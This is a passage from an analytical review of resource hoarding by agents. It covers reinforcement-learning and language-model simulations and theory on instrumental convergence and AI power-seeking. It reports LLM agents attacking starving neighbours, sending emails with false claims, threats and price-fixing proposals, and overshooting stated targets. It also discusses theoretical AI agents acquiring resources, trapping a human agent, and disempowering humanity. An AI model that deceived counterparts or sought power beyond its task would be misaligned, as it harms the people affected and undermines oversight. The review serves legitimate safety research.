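Other participants can also reduce the store an agent needs. A bank can often pay others out of the money it receives from them, so it may be able to wait for incoming payments instead of setting aside its own funds. *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007) simulates banks that learn how much to set aside. The simulated banks set aside more when delays were more expensive relative to funds. Systems with fewer banks used less money for the same volume of payments.

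Rivalry may explain part of that difference, but a bank in a smaller system may also find it easier to match incoming and outgoing payments. Of the money a bank sets aside, only the part beyond the largest amount it draws on during the day is surplus.

### Separating rivals from uncertainty

An experiment with four versions of Fruit Market could separate the buffer motive from the motives that depend on rivals. Trees would regrow either every 50 steps or after a random time averaging 50. Agents would train either alone or in groups, with the same number of trees per agent. The motives predict these surpluses:

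| Motive | Alone, steady supply | Alone, variable supply | Rivals, steady supply | Rivals, variable supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | None | Larger when supply varies more | None | Same as for a lone agent |
| Pre-emption | None | None | Larger when rivals strip trees sooner | Larger still, since lost fruit is harder to replace |
| Denial | None | None | Depends on what rivals need | Larger if shortages hurt rivals more |
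| Protection against theft | None | None | Enough to cover expected losses | Covers the buffer as well |
| Bargaining strength | None | None | Enough to wait for a better offer | Larger, since waiting is riskier |

The version with rivals and a steady supply is the most informative, because a surplus there could not be a response to trees that fruit irregularly. But rivals may still empty a tree before an agent reaches it, so the experiment needs a further control for this uncertainty. The experimenter could record when rivals take fruit and then train a lone agent in a world where fruit disappears at the same times. If the lone agent stores as much as agents in the group, caution about supply is enough to explain the surplus.

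If agents in the group store more, the experimenter can remove one motive at a time and retrain. Giving each agent trees that only it can harvest would remove pre-emption. Making inventories impossible to rob would remove the need to protect against theft, and fixing prices would remove the bargaining motive. To remove denial, the experimenter could replace the rivals with agents that take the same amount of fruit but gain nothing from it and do not compete for anything else.

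Existing studies cover parts of this design, but in different environments. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent has a steady source of apples but no inventory. Kuriksha's and Kaplowitz's households face variable incomes without rivals. Garbus and Pollack's agents come closest to having rivals and a steady supply, since the same amount of food appears each day, though in different places. Fruit Market combines other players with an uncertain supply, but its players can also trade. Because the studies also differ in rewards, storage rules and training methods, comparing stores across them cannot isolate the effect of rivals.

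## Language-model agents in survival simulations

The agents described so far learned their behavior in the environments where researchers studied them. A prompted language model starts with tendencies learned from human text, which includes survival stories and strategy game guides, and from its developer's later training. It may therefore store energy from the first step, before it could have observed whether a reserve helps.

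The definition of hoarding still applies to language-model agents, but it is harder to tell a useful buffer from excess. Making that distinction requires a return, and some of these agents receive no reward, only a description of the rules.

### A survival world with no stated goal

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a 30-by-30 grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents with simple fixed rules compete for sugar. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one cell and 1 unit to stay still. If it steps onto an energy source, it gains 50 units and the source disappears, but sources regenerate over time. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also give energy to a nearby agent, kill a nearby agent and take its energy, or reproduce, which uses 150 units.

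At each step, the model receives its current energy, the positions of nearby sources and agents, and its notes from the last three steps. It then writes a summary, its thoughts, an action and a new note. Masumori and Ikegami used eight models, all since superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google.

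The prompt explains that agents can die but doesn't tell them to survive, gather energy or reproduce. However, the status report gives each agent's age in "steps survived" and lists its descendants, which may suggest to a model that both matter.

### How much energy the agents kept

The largest surplus comes from a test in which each agent was alone. GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps when the prompt listed the coordinates of nearby sources. All the models gathered two to three times as much with coordinates as with a map drawn in text characters. Masumori and Ikegami do not specify whether the 3,000 units are the agent's total intake or what it held at the end. Moving at every step uses only 400 units, so an agent that took in 3,000 would still have at least 2,600 left.

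Collecting 3,000 units takes 60 sources, or one every 3.3 steps. An agent that moves constantly uses about 7 units between sources, so almost everything this agent held was surplus. It could have left the sources alone, and standing still would have halved its consumption. Its collecting therefore counts as hoarding under the definition.

This is weak evidence about motive, though, because storage carried no penalty. In the newsvendor calculation, the critical ratio is 1 when leftover units carry no penalty, so the formula gives no stopping point. Walking to a source one cell away uses one more unit than standing still and brings in 50.

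Masumori and Ikegami then allowed agents to reproduce, using only GPT-4o-mini to limit costs. Most agents reproduced when they had little more than the required 150 units, but a substantial minority had far more. Part of the excess comes from energy arriving 50 units at a time, which can take an agent from 149 units to 197 in one move. Agents also have a reason to keep a reserve, since one that reproduces with exactly 150 has nothing left for its next step.

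Masumori and Ikegami interpret the larger reserves as a conservative strategy, but the same agents' reserves varied widely from one birth to the next. Masumori and Ikegami's fitted curve gives a standard deviation of about 175 units for an agent that averaged 300 units when it reproduced. An agent saving up to a fixed level would vary much less, so some of these reserves may have built up while the agent was choosing other actions.

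One example in the paper's appendix shows an agent keeping a surplus that it could have used. After 20 steps it has 343 units of energy, enough to reproduce twice, and the population of 24 is well below the limit of 60. Ten energy sources are in view, several of them two moves away, so it needs about 4 units to restock. It stays where it is, shares nothing and writes a note about "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation". The note may not give the model's real reason, since the agent did not walk to the nearest source. The example shows that agents sometimes keep a large surplus, but not how often.

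In a world with two rich patches and at most 60 agents, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had ample energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Masumori and Ikegami mapped the agents' positions, not their energy, so this difference does not show that only GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped acquiring energy once they had enough. An agent that settles with 1,000 units still has a surplus of nearly 1,000. The population limit also kept agents from using energy to reproduce, which had taken more energy than any other action.

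### Attacks by starving agents

The study is better known for its attack rates, which are not evidence of hoarding. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and both Gemini models in 50%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83.3%. These agents had no surplus to gain, because even one that took all of its neighbour's energy would eventually use every unit.

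When the prompt also told the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but the percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations for sharing also fit exactly six trials. With six trials, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time.

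In another experiment, agents were told to fetch treasure from the far side of a lethal poison zone. Several models that had always obeyed when the path was safe obeyed in only a third of trials when they had to cross the poison. This result also concerns the risk of death, not how much agents stockpile.

### Stocks and scarcity in newer simulations

A 2026 follow-up by Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, measured how agents' behavior changes with age. They started each run with 50 GPT-4o-mini agents, which used between 0.5 and 2 units of sugar per step, and followed them for up to 200 steps. Agents chose to move 65 to 75% of the time in their first five steps, but only 20 to 35% after step 100. Moroni and colleagues suggest that the survivors had accumulated so much sugar that looking for more was no longer worthwhile. These results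 may not apply to newer models.

That would be a form of stopping once they had enough, but the results have other explanations. Agents moved 84% of the time when they could see one neighbour and 42% when they could see none. At least four fifths of the population died in every configuration, so older agents probably had fewer neighbours to react to. An agent that stays put also still gathers any sugar in its cell, which regrows by one unit every two steps. In runs where agents used 0.5 units per step, one cell could feed an agent indefinitely.

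In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small language models use energy to generate text and earn it by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. Larger models use more energy per token, which is a word or part of a word. Generating 1,000 tokens uses 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. An agent that runs out of energy is inactive until another agent donates some. The agents are prompted to survive and to maximise either their own energy or the group's total.

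A large balance is therefore a high score rather than a hoard, as it was for coins in Zheng and colleagues' economy. In a version where larger models used no more energy than smaller ones, one agent earned 2.76 units for every unit it spent. At that rate it gained roughly 3,700 units over the 30 rounds, enough for about 50 more rounds of spending. No agent donated anything in this version, even when told to maximise the group's total. But every agent was active, and donating energy to another agent would not have changed the total.

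When agents did run out of energy, whether others donated to them depended largely on the instruction. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated in the standard version, while those told to maximise the group's total often revived the two largest models, even though those models used more energy than they earned. The most generous agent used 29% of its actions to donate, giving away energy it needed, and ran out itself in two of five runs.

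Hansen and colleagues also cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6. Agents that keep reserves as a precaution might be expected to save more when jobs are scarcer. Among agents maximising their own energy, the three smallest models still survived every round. One of the two larger models was active for an average of 9.2 rounds, down from 14.0, and the other for 7.2, up from 5.2. Agents spent somewhat less energy per round, which may reflect either caution or a shorter job list to process. The cut was also mild, since six jobs still left one for each of the five agents.

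Scarcity had a different effect in a business simulation with more recent models. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The 13 models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. A language-model judge classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. Software checked the factual claims against the simulation's records.

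An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email when its inventory was in the lowest quarter for that run (odds ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If 12% of an agent's emails were misaligned when it had enough stock, that ratio would raise the share to about 18% when stock was low. The association was weaker with judges from two other model families, with odds ratios of 1.36 and 1.31, and both confidence intervals included 1, the value for no association. The odds ratio was 1.10 when Li and colleagues counted only emails that all three judges had flagged.

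The link Li and colleagues found between low stock and false claims is evidence about shortage rather than surplus. They did not assign inventories at random, so something else, such as a difficult period for the business, may have caused both. If the shortage did cause the false claims, agents may have misled others to get more stock, or may have been too busy to check their facts. An experiment could give randomly chosen agents extra stock and test whether their emails became more honest. That would show whether a reserve changes how an agent treats others, but not whether agents build reserves for that purpose.

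### Emptying a shared lake

Other simulations measure how much agents take from a shared resource, and they are easy to mistake for studies of hoarding. Piatti and colleagues introduced the best-known one, GovSim, in 2024. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of that work. In one GovSim scenario, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the fish population collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. In an equivalent scenario, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture.

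Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. They can catch 10 tons each per month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. In three runs per model, GPT-4-turbo agents caught this amount every month, for a total of 120 tons each over 12 months. GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake. GPT-4o agents preserved the lake but caught only 71 tons each of the 120 they could have taken.

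GPT-4o-mini agents overused the lake, but this was not hoarding, because a ton of fish counts as gain as soon as an agent catches it, and agents have no separate need for fish and no later use for it. The agents also scored poorly, collecting 20 tons each when 120 were available. When the prompt stated how much the group could take without reducing next month's fish, the agents sustained the lake for all 12 months and collected the full 120 tons each. Without that information, they had apparently failed to work out the limit or to apply it.

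*Draining the Energy Commons* provides newer evidence of overuse, but its main measure has the same limitation of describing the shared reserve rather than any agent's inventory. It records how far and for how long the reserve stays below the level at which it regrows fastest.

### Overshooting a stated target

The clearest test of whether language models can stop when they have enough is to give them a target, because it defines how much is enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, to keep a quantity near 100. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, which raised the quantity, and a random change then moved it up or down. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. The prompt included the full history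 of actions and rewards.

Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often kept both in range at first and then drove one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's consumption towards the second quantity rose by 5 units each step, from 15 to 35. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units per step, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above the target. At that step, it gained 325 points for consuming and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target. Consuming nothing would have been better, since the random changes lowered the quantity slightly on average.

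The error took a different form in another run, where GPT-4o-mini controlled both quantities for about 40 steps before the second began to climb, ending 227 units too high. Pihlakas and Kuriakose print selected runs and do not give average scores, so readers can see the failures but cannot tell how often they occur.

In another task, the models divided 10 units per step between two totals. The reward for each total grew with its logarithm, so an extra unit added more reward when the total was small. The models also lost points when the totals were far apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing the units fairly evenly, but from step 11 in one run it put all of them into the first total, which reached 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. By then, putting ten more units into the smaller total would have earned almost seven times as much as putting them into the larger one.

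The overshooting in both tasks is overconsumption, since what the model consumes goes directly into the quantity it is supposed to control, and neither task has an inventory that the agent can save and use later. The failure is relevant to hoarding because it could fill an inventory if an agent had one. It also shows that a bounded reward does not guarantee bounded behaviour in a prompted model, which receives the penalties as text but is not trained on them.

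### Why a language model might keep gathering

These results are consistent with four explanations for a prompted agent's surplus. The agent may be keeping a buffer, imitating how people write about games and survival, gathering without a rule for when to stop, or failing to track a target. These explanations can overlap, since a model might start gathering in imitation of survival stories and continue because it has no stopping rule.

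Agents in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation can starve, so they have a reason to keep a reserve of energy. An agent with 200 units can move for 100 steps without finding food, and GPT-4.1, which found a source every three or four steps, would very rarely go that long without one. A store of 2,600 units would cover 1,300 steps. Keeping that much was not a mistake, since the agent could not know how long the simulation would last and storing energy had no penalty. But the risk of starvation explains the first few hundred units much better than the next two thousand.

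A simulation with two resources, only one of which agents need to survive, could separate caution from general accumulation. The Survival Arena in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) is such a simulation, and it runs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no strategic advice in the prompt. Agents die if they run out of food but not if they run out of tokens, which they use for trade and signalling. If agents store resources mainly to avoid starvation, they should build up food first and keep few tokens beyond what they expect to spend.

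Masumori and Ikegami favour an explanation close to imitation, in which models absorb reasoning about survival during training because human writing is full of it. GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the game version could support this, because only the description had changed. They also conclude that GPT-4o's attacks under the original prompt reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic game-playing. This does not follow, because the original prompt already reads like the rules of a survival game, and calling it a game may have led GPT-4o to draw on a different kind of text, in which players cooperate or treat one another fairly. Masumori and Ikegami also do not report whether the extra sentence changed how much energy agents stored.

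Curvo and colleagues found a stronger effect of wording on overuse. They replaced the lake with a shared house where agents had to remove rubbish, and kept the mathematics equivalent. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, emptied the lake in every run but kept the house habitable for the full 12 months in every run. Some agents in the house version discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores, but none did in the fishing version. Wording may also affect how much agents keep, which could be tested by renaming energy as something people don't usually collect and leaving the rules unchanged.

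The lack of a stopping rule is the simplest explanation for GPT-4.1's 3,000 units. Each source was worth collecting on its own, and nothing in the rules made the sixtieth less attractive than the first. An agent that repeats this choice will accumulate energy at a steady rate without planning to build a large store. If this explanation is right, the agent's stock should depend on how long the simulation lasts and how many sources are nearby, and hardly at all on how uncertain the supply is. GPT-4.1-mini did stop gathering without an explicit instruction, but only after reproduction was no longer possible.

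The models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's experiments had a target and saw a penalty for exceeding it, so a missing rule cannot explain why they overshot. Their success with one quantity also shows that they could follow such a rule. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose several causes, including a tendency to repeat recent actions and a default towards maximising a single reward. The sequence 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 looks like repetition, since a language model trained to predict text is good at continuing a pattern. Masumori and Ikegami's agent with 343 units also repeated whole sentences in its notes from one step to the next.

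GPT-4o-mini also made the opposite error, taking too little, in a third task where it harvested a resource that regrew to a limit of 20 units. Near the end of one run, the resource was at its limit and the model was repeatedly taking 2, 3 and 4 units in turn. By the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 at every step without lowering the stock. Repetition of its own earlier choices would explain both errors, so it fits better than a general drive to maximise, which would explain only the overshooting.

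## Does almost any goal give a reason to acquire resources?

The explanations for hoarding so far depend on the details of each case, such as a hunger penalty, a rival or the text a model learned from. A more general argument is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. This is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means. If the thesis is right in its strongest form, we should expect a capable agent to hoard, and we would need a special explanation for one that stops gathering.

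In *The Basic AI Drives*, an influential early version of this argument, Omohundro (2007) claimed that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro named space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost all goals. His example was a robot that only wants to play chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

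In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis the wording that later authors usually quote. He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

### The argument in steps

Applied to resources, the argument has three premises:

1. More resources widen the range of things an agent can achieve.
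2. Most goals are easier to achieve from a wider range.
3. Capable agents take what serves their goals.

The first premise is nearly true by definition if an agent can leave spare units unused without penalty. A chess robot with two computers can do everything it could do with one, and probably more. But the next unit may add very little, and in the simplified fruit world an agent gains nothing by keeping a fourth fruit.

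More options help only if one of them serves the goal better. The chess robot gains from a second computer if the computer lets it search more moves, but a robot that already wins every game gains almost nothing. A few goals give an agent a reason not to acquire resources. For example, the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

Most of the philosophical objections apply to the third premise, which moves from what would help an agent to what the agent does. Acquiring a resource takes time and may conflict with the agent's other goals. A learning agent may never discover that the resource is useful.

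The premises can be true and still support only a modest conclusion. How much an agent has reason to acquire depends on what each further unit adds:

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The agent acquires some resources | At least one unit helps by more than it costs |
| It acquires more than its expected need | Extra units still help by more than they cost, for example as a buffer |
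| It acquires resources without limit | However much the agent has, the next unit helps by more than it costs |

*Rational agents have universal drives* adds two reasons to acquire resources early: an agent can use them for longer, and it gains a first-mover advantage in keeping others from using them. The first-mover advantage matters only if the agent has rivals. Longer use benefits a lone agent too, but only for resources that keep working while the agent holds them, such as computers. Picking a fruit early doesn't let the agent eat it more than once.

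### Measuring what a position allows

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of a wider range into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and they measure it by asking how well an agent in a given state could do under many possible reward functions. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

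The reward function R assigns a reward to every state, and V\*(s) is the highest return any policy can get from s under R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining return into a reward per step. For example, an agent that earns 1 at every later step has a remaining return of γ/(1 − γ), which the factor converts to 1.

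Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end stays there forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there will choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If it has to come straight back from the neighboring state, its POWER is only 0.58 at a discount factor of 0.99, because it can collect that state's reward at most every other step.

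Suppose the example is extended to n states, each of which the agent can reach in one step and stay in. POWER is then n/(n + 1), which rises with every added option but by less each time. Ten options give 0.909 and eleven give 0.917. Even a small penalty per option therefore gives the agent a reason to stop adding them. If it lost 0.01 reward per step for each option it kept open, it would gain on average from a ninth option but not from a tenth.

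Turner and colleagues prove that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make POWER-seeking optimal for most reward functions. The symmetry is that one choice's set of possible futures contains a copy of the other's, with different states in it. Suppose going left leads to outcome A, while going right lets the agent choose between B and C, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Any reward function that makes A the best outcome has a counterpart with the rewards of A and B swapped, which makes going right optimal. Of the six ways to assign three different rewards to the outcomes, two make going left optimal and four make going right optimal.

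An agent whose best outcome is B goes right because B is there, and C makes no difference to it. These agents don't have to value options for their own sake. The theorem describes what an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal should expect.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the theory to policies that agents actually learn. The difference matters in Fruit Market, where agents trained without a hunger penalty did not learn to carry the spare fruit they needed for profitable trade. (A single agent that did so would have found nobody to trade with, so the failure belonged to the whole population.)

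POWER also depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. The claim about "most" reward functions avoids this problem by counting rearrangements of the rewards, but designers do not choose reward functions by shuffling rewards among states.

POWER applies to a store of resources only indirectly. An agent's inventory is part of the state, so if every state gets its own random reward, holding four apples is equally likely to be better or worse than holding three. Four apples give the agent more POWER if they let it reach more states. They would in a world where an agent can drop fruit freely but can't easily find more, because four apples can always become three. If nobody can drop or eat fruit, a large stock might make more states unreachable than reachable.

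### A model with resources in it

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that uses resources in a universe divided into regions. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources, return them or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if the score there is the same whatever happens.

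Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and yields something extra. They compare it to building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. Suppose a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and it requires only resources that one of the agent's best plans leaves idle. They first prove that at least one best plan then takes resources from that region. They next prove that every best plan does so if the resources gained let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Their third theorem extends this to regions the agent cares about, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

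The difference between "at least one" and "every" matters a lot for hoarding. Under the first theorem, the agent can pick up resources it will never use, since they do it no harm, but it would do equally well to leave them. Under the second, it must acquire resources, but only because a better plan will use them. The agent needs these resources, however many there are, so taking them is not hoarding.

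Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe divided into regions with equal numbers of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region with four bits, while two other regions that matter equally to it contain eight 0s between them. It burns all four bits in the first region and uses the energy to turn four of the 0s into 1s. It then burns two of the remaining four 0s for the energy to change the other two, leaving no energy stored.

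If the other regions contained only two 0s, the agent would need to burn only two bits and would gain nothing by burning the other two. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent burns all the bits in the indifferent region, or all but one, when the other regions contain at least as many 0s (unmet wants) as that region has bits.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue from their model that abundant resources elsewhere are not enough to stop a powerful agent from taking other people's, contrary to a common objection. The agent will take from both regions unless stripping the one other people occupy would use up more resources than it yields. They also argue that an agent will trade with others only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

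However, the model assumes that extra resources are never harmful, which rules out storage costs. It also assumes that the agent can find the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model may be little help in predicting what a limited agent would discover, and that it covers other agents only if the first agent has some way to predict how they will respond.

### Two agents in a maze

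Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to a maze with two agents, Agent H representing a human and Agent A representing a powerful AI. This let them measure whether a position that is good for one agent tends to be bad for the other.

Agent H first learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions while Agent A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze Agent H's policies and train Agent A to respond to them as well as it can, using its own random reward functions. They don't let Agent H adapt in turn because they assume that a powerful AI would learn much faster than a human. An agent's POWER at a pair of positions is its average return from there, rescaled as before, when both agents follow their learned policies.

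The maze has 31 cells, so the two agents can occupy 961 pairs of positions, or 930 if they are not allowed to share a cell. Harris and Suo drew the agents' rewards independently, which means that knowing one agent's goal reveals nothing about the other's. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER over all pairs of positions:

| Rule | Discount factor 0.1 | Discount factor 0.99 |
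|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

A negative correlation means that positions with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other. For example, when the agents could share a cell, short-sighted Agent H had a POWER of 0.680 with Agent A in a corridor next to it, and 0.653 with Agent A at a junction, where Agent A had more ways to move.

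Forbidding the agents to share a cell reversed that ranking. Agent A now blocked Agent H's way in the corridor, and Agent H's POWER there fell to 0.640, compared with 0.651 when Agent A was at the junction. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart, which made the correlation less negative.

Far-sighted agents became more opposed under the same rule because Agent A could trap Agent H. Agent A's POWER was highest when Agent H was in one of two cells of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze and Agent A was close enough to block the exit. Agent H's POWER was much lower in those cells. Harris and Suo say the effect appeared quite suddenly as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9, but they do not publish the data. A long horizon makes blocking more valuable because Agent A needs a few steps to get into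 place before it benefits.

Although the agents' goals are called "independent," each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so Agent A changes Agent H's reward just by moving. If each reward depended only on that agent's own cell, and the agents could share cells, neither would affect the other and the correlation would be zero. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore reflect this dependence as well as Agent A's advantage of learning second. The dependence probably also explains why trapping Agent H is useful, since trapping it gives Agent A more control over the pairs of positions that determine its own reward.

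Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. In early tests, they noticed that Agent A's behaviour during Agent H's training affected the results fairly strongly. The main limitation for studying hoarding is that the maze contains nothing to collect. Harris and Suo calculate how valuable positions are, but no agent stores anything or aims at POWER itself.

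### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that supporters of the thesis are too quick to infer that an agent will do what would help it. He separates two claims in Bostrom's statement. The first, "Goal Realization", is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, "Goal Pursuit", is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

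The second claim does not follow from the first, because agents can have several goals at once. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

Arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe depend on an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". For it to be true, many agents would have to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Many people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly any want to rule the world. Evidence that an agent collects some resources, or even a large surplus, therefore does little to support this claim.

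Supporters can reply that an AI might lack the values that restrain Thorstad. He answers that slightly wrong values would not be enough to remove that restraint. The AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm. Thorstad doubts that training errors will go that far in systems that understand human values. He asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

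That answer is weak evidence of how an agent would act during a long task. A model can state a sensible limit without keeping to it. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's experiments, for instance, small language models overshot targets stated in their prompts. However, failing to keep to a limit is different from planning to gain power.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Thorstad and other critics. He agrees that existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions. Turner and colleagues assume an agent that maximizes discounted rewards, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a universe made of separate regions. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events intervene, and each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in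 advance.

In this more general setting, Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he proves that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. When two options are unranked, the thesis doesn't predict which one the agent will choose.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent must pick either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option lets it choose between two outcomes. The risky option has a 50% chance of letting it choose among ten outcomes and a 50% chance of leaving it with one outcome it cannot choose. Each outcome is independently either good enough for the agent, with a utility of 1, or worthless, with a utility of 0.

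If each outcome has a 10% chance of being good, the safe option has an expected utility of 0.19 and the risky one 0.38. A demanding agent should want the ten options, even at the risk of having no choice. If each outcome has a 90% chance of being good, the expected utilities are 0.99 for the safe option and 0.95 for the risky one. An observer who doesn't know how demanding the agent is cannot say which option gives it more power. The same difficulty arises when an agent has to choose between a secure store of one resource and a chance at several others.

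Tarsney argues that power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If an agent cares only about outcomes and one option lets it bring about any outcome it likes, it has no reason to choose another, whatever its goal. The details of the goal then matter much less for predicting what the agent will do. Few agents in simulated worlds are in that position, and a small surplus, such as a dozen spare apples, does not bring them close to it.

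Tarsney also explains why even a modest default tendency to seek power could matter for safety. If agents tend to seek power unless something prevents it, developers may struggle to confirm before deployment that training has removed the tendency. This reply doesn't establish Thorstad's strongest claim, but it shifts some of the burden of proof to those who say the tendency will be harmless.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He uses decision theory to ask how an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. He finds that such an agent is biased towards keeping its desires unchanged, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that leave less to chance. But he does not think the agent is more likely than not to choose in ways that increase its resources.

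Random desires can produce a bias against leaving outcomes to chance. Suppose an agent chooses among two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and each outcome's utility is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number. It is therefore the best option only 29% of the time, rather than the one third expected if all three options were equally likely to be best.

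One reply to Gallow's conclusion is that resources help an agent mainly by improving its later choices, so analysing a single choice between outcomes leaves out most of their value. This reply is stronger when a resource can affect many later decisions than when it has only one use. Gallow's bias against chance might also favour storing some resources, since a spare fruit makes an agent's next meal depend less on whether the trees ripen. That would be a reason to keep a buffer against bad luck, but not to keep collecting once the risk is covered.

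### What stops an agent from acquiring more

Each additional unit of a resource takes effort to get, has to be stored and may cause trouble with others. Suppose the n-th unit adds 10/n to an agent's utility, so the first adds 10 and the second 5. If these drawbacks subtract 1.1 per unit, the agent should stop at nine units. If they subtract 2.1, it should stop at four. Further units would still be useful for the agent's goal, but they would add less utility than their drawbacks subtract.

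The limit disappears if acquiring each unit takes no effort, and it rises if having resources makes it easier to acquire more. A lone forager with a machine that finds and stores fruit has reason to gather much more than one that has to search on foot. Supporters of the thesis can therefore accept that today's agents have reasons to stop and still expect a much more capable agent to keep acquiring for longer. An agent has reason to acquire resources without limit only if the benefit of each additional unit always outweighs the effort of getting it, which depends on the world as well as the agent.

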